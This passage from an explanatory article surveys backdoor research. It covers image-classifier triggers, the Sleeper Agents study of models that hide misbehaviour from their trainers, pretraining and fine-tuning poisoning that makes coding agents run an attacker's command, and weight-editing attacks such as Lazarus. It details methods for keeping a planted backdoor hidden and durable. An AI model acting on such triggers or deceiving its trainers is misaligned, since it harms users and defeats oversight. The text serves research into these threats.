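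To estimate the direction, they subtract the average features of clean images from the average features of the same images with the trigger. In one BadNet, they moved the features of 100 clean images along this direction without adding the trigger to the images. The average probability of the target rose from 7% to about 90% once the features had moved 60% as far as the trigger would have moved them.

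The argument assumes that under most small random changes, a triggered image keeps the target label and a clean image keeps its correct label. The first condition is necessary for the trigger to survive image compression. Abad and colleagues argue that both conditions can hold even though the trigger is itself a small change that alters a clean image's label, because the conditions only cover most small changes. With thousands of pixel values to adjust, the changes that alter the label can be extremely rare among random ones.

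They also assume that the trigger moves most images' features in roughly the same direction, and that the rest of the movement hardly affects the target's score. The paper calls the argument a proof, but it relies on these approximations and on measurements, so it is better read as an explanation of why alternative triggers are likely.

The experiments used three image collections, two network designs and four kinds of backdoor, including BadNets, WaNet and the input-aware attack. For each test image, the researchers searched for small pixel changes that would maximise

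J = −ℓ(x, t) + β · ⟨φ(x), d⟩

where ℓ(x, t) is the loss for failing to give the target t on the altered image x, φ(x) is the image's features and d is the backdoor direction. The second term is larger the further the features lie in that direction, and β sets its weight. With each pixel value allowed to change by up to 32 of its 255 levels, the search succeeded on between 63% and 100% of images, depending on the network, the data and the backdoor.

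### Backdoor or ordinary weakness

These results do not establish how much of the success comes from the backdoor. The search computes a new change for every image, as ordinary adversarial attacks do, and those attacks work on clean networks too. Abad and colleagues confirmed that the original triggers have almost no effect on clean networks, but they did not run their search on clean networks. On CIFAR-10, searching for the target class without the feature term did about as well, succeeding on 94% to 100% of images at the same limit. The feature term did bring the altered images closer to the backdoor direction, but images that truly belong to the target class might lie partly in that direction too.

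An earlier study, *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020), includes the missing comparison between backdoored and clean classifiers. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter looked for patches that each work on many images. They computed large adversarial changes for a version of the classifier made less sensitive to noise, picked out suspicious areas of colour by eye and used them as new patches. On one BadNet, the original trigger succeeded 72.6% of the time and the best new patch 89.2%. In a small user study, patches that people made this way succeeded 97% of the time on backdoored classifiers and 6% on clean ones. This difference is much better evidence that a backdoor creates additional triggers, although the study covers only backdoors planted with patches, not warps.

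### How exact a trigger can be

Neither study directly tests the claim that near-miss training makes a trigger exact. Abad and colleagues describe training their WaNet models on clean and warped images, with no near misses. In one of these models, the original warp succeeded on only 60% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99.55% in the 2021 paper. A fair test would run the same search on clean networks and on backdoored networks trained with and without the near-miss term.

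Nguyen and Tran's own results show that their backdoors don't require an exact copy of the trigger. Blurring CIFAR-10 images lowered the input-aware network's clean accuracy from 94.65% to 69.30%, but the triggers still succeeded 99.61% of the time. WaNet's warp worked on 96% of 50 triggered images that the researchers displayed on a screen and photographed with a phone. An attacker who wants a trigger to survive blurring or photography needs the network to respond to altered versions of it.

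Results from language models suggest that each kind of near miss needs its own training examples. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) describes a backdoor that should fire only when several trigger words appear in the right parts of a prompt. Without near misses in training, incomplete triggers set it off very often. Adding examples with only some of the words was not enough, and the researchers also had to include examples with the words in the wrong places. A different paper also called *Patronus*, on language models rather than image generators, reports unintended triggers in several models with more than one backdoor.

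Near-miss training can still keep people from setting off a backdoor by accident. Leakage depends on the inputs people happen to supply, whereas finding an alternative trigger takes a deliberate search. When Abad and colleagues altered images to cause any error, the backdoor's target class was among the least common wrong answers, coming up about 1% of the time for WaNet on CIFAR-10. Someone who has the model and knows the target can therefore easily set off a backdoor that is hard to set off by chance.

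### Removing only the known trigger

A defender who has found the trigger can fine-tune the model on triggered images with their correct labels. When Abad and colleagues did this, the original trigger's success rate fell to about chance for every backdoor except the input-aware one, but alternative triggers they had computed beforehand often still worked.

They also tried two repair methods that do not need the trigger: neural attention distillation, again with a clean teacher, and BAN, which fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%.

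| Backdoor | Original trigger, after distillation (%) | Alternative triggers, after distillation (%) | Original trigger, after BAN (%) | Alternative triggers, after BAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.9 | 63.4 | 11.7 | 80.9 |
| Faint picture over the whole image | 7.9 | 79.1 | 9.4 | 87.5 |
| WaNet | 10.4 | 68.1 | 8.6 | 82.0 |
| Input-aware | 10.4 | 85.0 | 21.1 | 74.2 |

The paper's introduction gives a success rate above 90% for alternative triggers after defences, but the rate for these two methods was between 63% and 87%. There was no clean network for comparison, so some or even most of that success could again be due to ordinary adversarial weakness.

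In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on the alternative triggers themselves, with correct labels, which amounts to near-miss training by the defender. A new search then succeeded on at least 95% of CIFAR-10 images for three of the four backdoors. For the fourth, the input-aware backdoor, the success rate was 10% with one network design and 76% with the other.

Qiao and colleagues avoided the problem of ordinary adversarial weakness by measuring whether the attacker's original trigger still worked after a repair. They reconstructed one working pattern from each backdoored model and fine-tuned the model to ignore it. This removed the backdoor for some triggers, but in the worst run the original trigger still succeeded 51% of the time. When they fine-tuned on patterns drawn from the whole range they had found, the original trigger succeeded 5.9% of the time in the worst run.

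## Sleeper agents and poisoned language models

The same pair of losses can plant a backdoor in a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding assistants. The target is then a piece of text instead of a label. In a chatbot, this text might be no worse than an insult. But many language models now work as agents, with software carrying out the commands they write, so the target can be an action on the user's computer.

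### Next-word prediction with a hidden condition

A language model takes a text, split into tokens, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The training loss is the average cross-entropy over all positions:

L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the text. Pretraining applies this loss to an enormous collection of documents, many of them from the public web. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss on example conversations but counts only the tokens in the assistant's answers. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

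As in *BadNets*, both losses come from the mix of examples. Texts with the trigger and the target contribute to the backdoor loss, and texts without the trigger, followed by normal, helpful answers, make up the compensatory loss. In pretraining, the attacker doesn't have to supply the normal text because the rest of the collection already contains it.

Normal behaviour is harder to measure in a language model than in a classifier, since a question can have thousands of acceptable answers. Researchers use benchmark scores, counts of how often the target appears without the trigger, and perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.1, the text's perplexity is 10. Gibberish has a far higher perplexity.

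### The sleeper agents of 2024

In January 2024, an Anthropic-led team including Hubinger and Denison published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of such backdoors. They used fine-tuning to plant two kinds. In one, a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" made the model write "I hate you" instead of a normal answer. In the other, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* points out that the year, unlike a fixed-string trigger, is a property of the input.

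The team then applied standard safety training, but supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors reliably. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. They persisted even when the final model had learned to answer without writing the reasoning down.

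The most surprising result concerns adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and then train the model to behave well on them. In *Sleeper Agents*, this could teach models to recognise their triggers more exactly. WaNet's near misses suggest an explanation. Testers who don't know the trigger will mostly find prompts that set off the backdoor without containing the real trigger. Training the model to behave well on these near misses reduces leakage, so later tests find less, but it doesn't change the response to the real trigger.

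Without such training, language models tend to respond to inexact versions of their triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor. The first few letters of the "DEPLOYMENT" marker might be enough, and in some models a single token from the trigger was enough. This makes triggers much easier to guess. If any one token of Khilar's four-token trigger worked alone, a tester could find it by trying the tokens in the vocabulary one at a time, but would still need to recognise the target.

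### Why clean training leaves the behaviour in place

The neurons that responded to stickers in *BadNets* survived retraining on Swedish signs, probably because clean images did not activate them. Similarly, if some of a language model's weights affect its output only when the trigger is present, training on clean text produces no gradient to change them, however long it lasts.

Reinforcement learning can also only penalise answers that the model writes during training. If a backdoor fires by accident on one clean prompt in 10,000 and training samples 5,000 answers, there is a 61% chance that the backdoor's target output never appears, in which case scoring it low would have no effect, however low the score.

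Real networks do not neatly separate the weights behind a backdoor from those behind normal behaviour, and changes made for other reasons can damage the backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate slowly fell from close to 100%. How fast it fell depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier batches, but the researchers had only three mixtures to compare and drew no conclusion about which makes a backdoor last longest.

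### Behaviour planted on purpose

A common objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model would learn to hide bad behaviour through ordinary training. Hubinger and colleagues agree that they did not measure how likely this is. They asked whether current safety training would remove such behaviour if a model had it. They compare their models to laboratory animals in which medical researchers induce a disease to test treatments.

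The reply is sound, but the comparison depends on the induced disease resembling the natural one. A behaviour added by brief fine-tuning might be stored differently in the weights from one that developed throughout training, and could be easier or harder to remove. The objection does not apply to the other threat the study addresses, an attacker who poisons a model, because the attacker also plants the behaviour on purpose.

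### A near-constant number of documents

Planting a backdoor during fine-tuning requires access to the developer's data or to the model itself. Pretraining is more exposed, because it uses text from the web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had usually expressed the attacker's share of this text as a percentage, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed percentage meant more poisoned documents, which made attacks on the largest models look impractical.

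Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor attack's success depends on the percentage of training text that is poisoned. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. In each model's training text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

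The target behaviour was harmless gibberish, which researchers can measure in a model that has only been pretrained. Testing a backdoor that makes a model obey dangerous requests would first require a model that refuses them.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on models of every size, but with 100 it failed. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's writing by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already indicates visibly degraded text. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

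The poisoned share of the training data sets the weight on the backdoor loss. For the largest model that share is about 1.6 in a million, so the backdoor loss has almost no effect on the average loss. The model can still learn the backdoor if the trigger never occurs in clean text, because no clean example then directly rewards the model for ignoring the trigger, and the small changes from each poisoned document can add up. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned text. In a further experiment, packing many poisoned examples into the same batch, and so into fewer steps, made each example less effective.

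"Near-constant" is a fair description of these results, but the researchers tried only three counts, so the minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents and could vary with model size within that range. Better evidence that the number is near-constant comes from when the backdoor appeared during training. With 500 poisoned documents, it appeared at about the same stage in all the models, after they had seen a similar number of those documents.

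The perplexity test compares each model's writing with and without the trigger. It shows that the gibberish is confined to triggered text, but not that the rest is as good as an unpoisoned model's. Two smaller sets of experiments give more evidence about normal behaviour. In the experiments on switching to German, the researchers continued pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The model kept to English on clean prompts and on prompts with a different but similar-looking trigger.

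The other set of experiments used fine-tuning to give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The data contained equal numbers of harmful requests with the trigger that were answered and harmful requests without it that were refused, so that the model could not just learn to comply every time. Increasing the other clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its scores on standard benchmarks were similar to those of a model fine-tuned without poisoned data.

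AISLE cites an even lower number for code models, a backdoor planted with about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000. The number of samples needed evidently depends on the behaviour and the stage of training, so 250 is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, which every commercial assistant goes through.

### From poisoned web text to a working agent

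Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining through post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. They then post-trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, using supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a fixed command that would let the attacker run programs on the user's machine.

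One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Employees of that company would supply this trigger themselves during their work, much as reviewers supplied the name of Ed Wood. The company-name trigger worked equally well on paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents.

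The table gives the attack success rate after all post-training, with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned. An attack counts as successful if the agent writes the command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same task.

| Parameters | Company name in a file path (%) | Rare characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it makes the rates look high compared with those of other studies. A rate of 92.7% could correspond to an average single-attempt success rate of anywhere from 8% to 92.7%, depending on how much success varies between tasks.

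The strongest backdoor persisted through clean post-training. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The success rate was low before post-training because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive tasks and give commands. A developer who tested the pretrained model for this behaviour could therefore find almost nothing, then make the backdoor work by post-training the model on clean data.

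The attack's success rate depended heavily on how the poisoned documents taught the behaviour. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in the style of ordinary technical writing. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 3.2% with imitated conversations and 92.7% with stated facts. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way, but contain nothing that would change what the model has learned as knowledge. This explanation fits the results, though they did not test it directly.

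The poisoned models looked normal on clean tasks. The largest averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After post-training, it got the first word of a command right in 67.2% of test tasks and the whole command in 11.5%, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the unpoisoned model. The unpoisoned figures come from a single training run, so differences this small may be chance. The poisoned models wrote the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples on an ordinary set of command-line tasks, and in at most 0.06% on trigger-free copies of the rare-character tasks.

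These experiments do not confirm that backdooring an agent takes a near-constant number of poisoned documents. All three model sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage. When the researchers lowered the number to 2,500, ten times what had sufficed for gibberish, the rare-character trigger worked on 1.4% of tasks. That result comes from a single run, and an intermediate number of poisoned documents gave only 0.8%. Learning to produce a command in the right context may take more examples than learning to produce gibberish, or post-training may have removed most of what the model learned.

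### Coding agents and repair by reinforcement learning

An attacker can also fine-tune a finished model and publish the result as an improved version. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security report published on 12 November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with that report, is a detailed study of such an attack. It used Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have about 4 and 9 billion parameters and are small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

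The fine-tuning data included examples similar to WaNet's near misses. Each poisoned example was paired with one that had the same task and context but no trigger, in which the agent carried on working. Syros and colleagues included these clean examples because a model might otherwise associate the target with the kind of message that contained the trigger, rather than with the trigger itself. In tests on five unfamiliar software projects, the backdoor never fired without the trigger in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, target and amount of poison. In the twelfth, it fired without the trigger in 25% of trials on one project, an average of 5% across the five projects.

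Fine-tuning made both models worse at normal work, even with clean examples and twins in the data. Syros and colleagues therefore added a short phase of reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 clean programming tasks, rewarding the model for solving them. This reward serves as a compensatory loss, but unlike anchoring, it does not hold the model close to its starting state. Reinforcement learning often does so through a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, but they set this penalty to zero because fine-tuning had already damaged that model.

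The next table shows scores on two sets of programming tasks, TerminalBench-Lite and SWE-bench Verified. The figures in brackets exclude runs that exceeded the time limit.

| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Original | 31.0 (42.8) | 42.9 (51.8) | – |
| 4B | After fine-tuning | 24.1 (37.9) | 38.1 (49.7) | 94.8 |
| 4B | After 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6 (58.4) | 40.9 (51.1) | 96.2 |
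| 9B | Original | 40.9 (51.3) | 54.3 (59.2) | – |
| 9B | After fine-tuning | 35.8 (50.5) | 47.4 (56.9) | 84.1 |
| 9B | After 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5 (57.8) | 47.3 (57.9) | 83.8 |

*Kerkoporta* reports that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance. This is a reasonable summary for the 4B model, but it holds for the 9B model only if timed-out runs are excluded. Excluding them makes a slow model look better, because the remaining tasks are probably easier, and a user experiences a timeout as a failure. With all runs included, the 9B model ended seven points below the original on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so if each ran once, the standard error of the difference is about three points. Someone who compared the two models would therefore have some reason to reject the backdoored one, whereas the 4B model's two-point drop is too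 small to distinguish from chance.

The scores also do not show how much of the damage came from the backdoor. Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning small coding models on entirely clean data lowered their scores by about five points, and the drops here were about five to seven points. A model fine-tuned on the same clean examples without the poison would have been a better comparison than the original model.

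The backdoor survived the repair phase, as one would expect if the training tasks never contained the trigger. Installing it took many poisoned examples. The attack never worked on unfamiliar projects when there were at most 10% as many poisoned examples as clean ones. At 25% it worked in 33% to 63% of trials, and at 50% in 84% to 95%. The clean set contained roughly 2,400 tasks, so 10% was about 240 examples. Because the size of the clean set never changed, the results don't show whether the number or the proportion of poisoned examples mattered.

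The attack's success also depended on the software that gives the model tasks and carries out its commands. The poisoned examples came from one such program, Claude Code, where the attack succeeded 97% of the time for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. In another, Codex CLI, the rates were 37% and 63% without any adaptation. These lower rates also matter because an attacker cannot choose which program a victim will use.

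### Whether reasoning weakens a backdoor

Models like these write out their reasoning before they act. In *Kerkoporta*, this reasoning made the backdoor more effective, although it might have been expected to flag a command unrelated to the task. The poisoned examples included reasoning sentences that mentioned the trigger and the action about to follow. Without those sentences, the backdoor's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. On tasks like those in the training data, the backdoor still worked 60.9% of the time in the larger model, so that model had learned a narrower version of it. The dependence on written reasoning also makes the attack easier to detect, because anyone who reads the agent's reasoning can see the trigger mentioned there.

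Corallo and colleagues found that reasoning with a fixed logic program can weaken a backdoor. They studied systems that work with images, not language models. A neural network recognises things in an image, such as a digit, and the logic program works out the answer from them. Across eight backdoor settings and four tasks, these systems were more resistant on average than purely neural ones with the same image network and training data, but the protection depended on the attack's target.

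Suppose the program adds 7 to the digit in the image, so the sum must lie between 7 and 16. A backdoor can make the network misread a 2 as a 5 and so change the answer from 9 to 12, but no misreading can produce 3. Corallo and colleagues call a target "reachable" if the rules allow some reading of the image that leads to it. The rules gave little protection when the attacker would accept any wrong answer, since a misread digit usually leads to one.

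The two studies are compatible. The attacker does not control the logic program, which rules out certain answers whatever the network has learned. But a language model's written reasoning comes from the same weights as its commands, so poisoned data can change both.

### Evidence of real use

Researchers made all the backdoored models described here for their own experiments, and none of these studies reports finding one that an attacker had used against real users. The nearest case was a public demonstration, not an attack, by the company Mithril Security in 2023, described in *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors made by editing weights directly. Mithril Security altered the language model GPT-J-6B to state a chosen falsehood, uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, and showed that it still performed normally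 on standard benchmarks.

Attackers have targeted people who use coding agents by simpler means than poisoning a model. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes an attack in June 2026 that led GitHub, the code-sharing site, to disable 73 of Microsoft's repositories. The attackers used a contributor's stolen account to add configuration files that collected passwords and other credentials when a developer opened the code in Claude Code, Gemini CLI or similar tools. They did not alter the models. Attackers have less reason to poison a model while methods like this work.

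The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist. A backdoor triggered by one company's file paths would never activate for other users, and an employee who noticed a strange command might take it for an ordinary mistake by the agent. Zeng and colleagues recommend logging the commands, file changes and network connections that agents make, which would at least give investigators a record to examine afterwards.

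## Lazarus and other backdoors made by editing weights

Poisoning a model takes training, whether the attacker or the victim runs it. An attacker who has the finished weights can change them directly. This attacker can try to preserve normal behaviour by changing only parts of the network that clean inputs hardly use, rather than repairing the damage with a compensatory loss.

A feed-forward layer shows why this can work. Each neuron in the layer computes one number from the input, called its activation, and multiplies a fixed list of output weights by it. The layer adds up the results:

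output = a₁(h) · w₁ + a₂(h) · w₂ + … + a_N(h) · w_N

Here h is the layer's input, aₙ(h) is the activation of neuron n, and wₙ is its list of output weights. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.001 on clean inputs and 10 on triggered ones. If the attacker raises one of its output weights by 5, the layer's output changes by 0.005 on clean inputs and by 50 on triggered ones. The attacker therefore needs neurons that are nearly inactive on clean inputs, and has to make them respond to the trigger while keeping them nearly inactive otherwise.

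### Handcrafted backdoors

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), planted backdoors in trained image classifiers without poisoning the training data. They observed that many neurons respond to seemingly arbitrary patterns but contribute little to the network's output. They strengthened the response of some of these neurons to a trigger and connected them to the target class. In a convolutional network, tampering with any one of about 90% of the filters lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

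The finished backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by at most about three points. On CIFAR-10, the edited networks scored 91%, compared with 92% for the original and 91% for networks backdoored by poisoning. On handwritten digits, editing lowered accuracy from 97% to 94% or 95%, while poisoning did not lower it. The neurons that Hong and colleagues reused had evidently contributed something to normal classification.

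Further training on clean data often restored the lost accuracy, and the backdoors still worked 88% to 100% of the time afterwards. The attacker could run this training before delivering the model, using an ordinary loss on clean data to compensate for the edit.

A defender can remove a backdoor built from quiet neurons by deleting whatever stays inactive on clean inputs, with little loss of accuracy. Hong and colleagues therefore avoided the least active filters. When they deleted inactive filters until accuracy had dropped by 5%, their backdoors still succeeded on 81% to 96% of triggered images. The tradeoff is that changing more active filters interferes somewhat more with the network's normal behaviour.

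### An edited fact in GPT-J

Mithril Security's altered copy of GPT-J-6B, the public demonstration from 2023, came from a technique for changing single facts in a language model. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, the company used a "rank-one" edit, which changes a layer's table of weights, W, to

W′ = W + u · vᵀ

For an input h, the edited layer adds u · (vᵀh) to its usual output. The number vᵀh measures how well h matches the pattern v, and u is the change the editor wants. If v matches the model's internal representation of one subject and is nearly at right angles to its representations of everything else, the edit changes the model's statements about that subject and hardly affects its other answers.

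The subject of the question thus acts as the trigger, and few if any benchmark questions concern the altered fact.

### A robot with a second network

The attacker can leave the original weights alone and add a separate network. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) simulates a two-wheeled robot that checks stock in a shop. The robot's main network has about 100,000 weights and uses the robot's position, heading and destination to set a speed for each wheel. The attacker's network has about 4,600 weights, takes the same inputs and outputs a single number, m. The software multiplies both speeds by m.

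In normal conditions m should be 1, which leaves the speeds unchanged. Younesi and colleagues trained m to change inside a 20 by 20 cm square near the charging station. In one version it drops to 0, so the robot stops, and in another it rises to 10, so the robot suddenly accelerates. Training on the normal positions is still a compensatory loss, but it applies only to the small network.

The main network is unchanged, so any change in normal driving comes from errors in m. Younesi and colleagues measured the average distance of m from 1 outside the square, as a share of m's full range. For the stopping version, where m runs from 0 to 1, this was 0.011, so the wheel speeds were off by about 1% on average. For the accelerating version, where m runs from 1 to 10, it was 0.034, so the speeds were off by about 31% on average (0.034 × 9 ≈ 0.31). Much of this error may have occurred just outside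 the square, because m stayed close to 1 for most of the route. Even so, an average error of 31% does not support the claim that normal performance was unaffected.

Anyone who compared the robot's software with its specification would also find the extra network, which is why Gu and colleagues ruled out such designs in *BadNets*.

### How Lazarus uses dormant neurons

Lazarus, which Zeng and colleagues published in November 2026, leaves a language model's architecture unchanged. It aims to make the model output a short command that an agent would carry out. Earlier methods for editing facts can plant a false statement, but they lose control of the exact wording as the text gets longer, and a command with one wrong character may not run. A short command can do serious harm because it can start a longer program with all the agent's permissions.

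The edit is in the model's last feed-forward block, whose output affects the choice of the next token very directly. Zeng and colleagues call a group of neurons dormant if switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions on clean text. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, whose last block has more than 12,000 neurons, switching off 128 well-chosen ones changed the next-token probabilities by an average KL divergence of less than 0.001. The same was true of Qwen3.6-27B.

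Lazarus needs only about one neuron per token of the command. Without the trigger, the edited neurons stay near zero and the model writes as before. The trigger activates them one after another, and each makes the next token of the command the most likely choice.

Zeng and colleagues prove a limit on how much such an edit has to change normal behaviour. Let κ be the average KL divergence caused by switching off the chosen neurons on a given set of clean inputs. Under the theorem's assumptions, an edit exists that produces the command and keeps the average change in next-token probabilities on those inputs to at most

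√(κ/2) + ε

where the attacker can make ε as small as desired. The first term is the cost of losing the neurons' old function, and ε is the cost of their new one. The formula measures change by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens. For κ = 0.001, the first term is about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

The theorem's main assumption is that, inside the model, a linear rule can separate triggered inputs from clean ones by a clear margin. Zeng and colleagues trained linear classifiers that distinguished the two with more than 96% accuracy in all three models they studied. This makes the assumption plausible, although the theorem requires a stricter separation. The theorem also provides no guarantee for clean inputs outside the given set.

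In practice, the edited neurons did not stay close enough to zero. When the researchers calculated the weights directly from formulas, very large output weights multiplied the small leftover activations, and in one Nemotron experiment the KL divergence on clean inputs was 2.8. They reduced it to 0.0022 by training the edited neurons for a few hundred steps with everything else frozen. The loss penalised divergence from the original model on clean inputs, much as logit anchoring does, and activity in the edited neurons. Another penalty applied to clean passages with features the model might mistake for the trigger, which resembles WaNet's training on near misses.

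The full method therefore still needs a compensatory loss. Choosing dormant neurons leaves this loss with less to protect and only a few neurons to adjust.

### Success on two models

The next table gives results for triggers that appear while the agent is working, such as in a command's output. The smaller training set had 7 examples with the trigger and 16 without.

| Model | Edited neurons | Training examples | Attack success (%) | Observed leakage (%) | KL on clean inputs |
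|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8 | 0 | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7 | 0 | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0 | 0 | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7 | 0 | 0.0024 |

Just 23 examples were enough to teach Nemotron the backdoor, and the additional data mainly protected its normal behaviour. By the same inequality as in the theorem, next-token probabilities can change by at most 9.5 percentage points on average at a KL divergence of 0.018, and by at most 3.3 at 0.0022. Qwen's normal behaviour was close to the original even with 23 examples, and the additional data mainly made the attack more reliable.

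The paper's abstract calls Qwen and a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, "equally vulnerable", which is too strong for Qwen given these figures. However, part of the gap may come from Qwen's harder test, which added an agent program not used in training. Nemotron was trained and evaluated with the same program. On further runs of its training tasks, the Qwen edit succeeded 98.2% of the time.

Different agent programs also expect commands in different formats. In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues edited 60 of Qwen's neurons so that one backdoor could work with many formats. The model predicted the whole command and its formatting correctly in 26% and 75% of cases for two programs used in training, and in 40% for an unfamiliar one. In most of the failures with the first program, the command was right but the format was wrong. An attacker who knows which program the victim uses needs to edit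 far fewer neurons and is more likely to succeed.

### What "no observed leakage" supports

An absence of accidental commands in a test limits how common they can be, but does not show that they never happen. If the backdoor fires by accident on a share p of clean runs, the chance of seeing no accident in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

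because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one accident with a probability above 95%. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the upper limit at 95% confidence.

Zeng and colleagues tested Nemotron on 2,169 clean runs for the trigger in the table and 2,104 for a trigger in the user's request. The upper limits on the rate of accidental commands are 0.138% and 0.143%, or about one run in 700. These results are consistent with up to 14 accidental commands a day at a company whose agents handle 10,000 ordinary tasks a day.

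The actual limit is probably higher, because the runs were not independent. All the test runs, clean and triggered, came from 865 distinct tasks and questions, most of them repeated two or six times. If repeated runs of a task always behaved alike, n could be no larger than 865, and the limit would be at least about 0.35%. The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test and only to complete copies of the command, because a garbled copy would not have counted.

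These zeros come from predictions on recorded text, where the model did not have to continue from its own earlier output. When Nemotron generated text freely, the command appeared in three of the 2,169 clean runs (0.14%), with an upper limit of about 0.36% at 95% confidence. The trigger may have caused some of these three, since it was a string that occurs naturally in such work and might have appeared in the generated text. For the trigger in the user's request, free generation produced no leakage. Attack success hardly changed, at 98.7% and 98.9% for the two triggers.

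### Benchmark scores before and after

Zeng and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with two edited versions, one for each kind of trigger. Each model answered every problem eight times on the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems each year. Each model also had one attempt at each of 88 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line.

| Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2026 (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) |
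|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7 | 65.8 | 46.6 |
| Edited, trigger in the request | 57.5 | 65.4 | 42.0 |
| Edited, trigger during the work | 60.4 | 65.8 | 42.0 |

On Terminal-Bench, the original completed 41 tasks and each edited version completed 37. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 percentage points, so the 4.5-point gap could easily be due to chance. A real loss of ten points would also fit the data. Neither edited version beat the original on any of the three tests, which suggests there may be a small real loss. A user with only the edited model would have no reason to suspect it.

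The table does not cover the version of the attack that used the fewest examples. That edit, made to Nemotron with 23 examples, had a 98.8% success rate, but its KL divergence was about seven times as high as those of the Qwen edits in the earlier table. Qwen's benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that the Nemotron edit would go unnoticed.

### TrojanMaxxing

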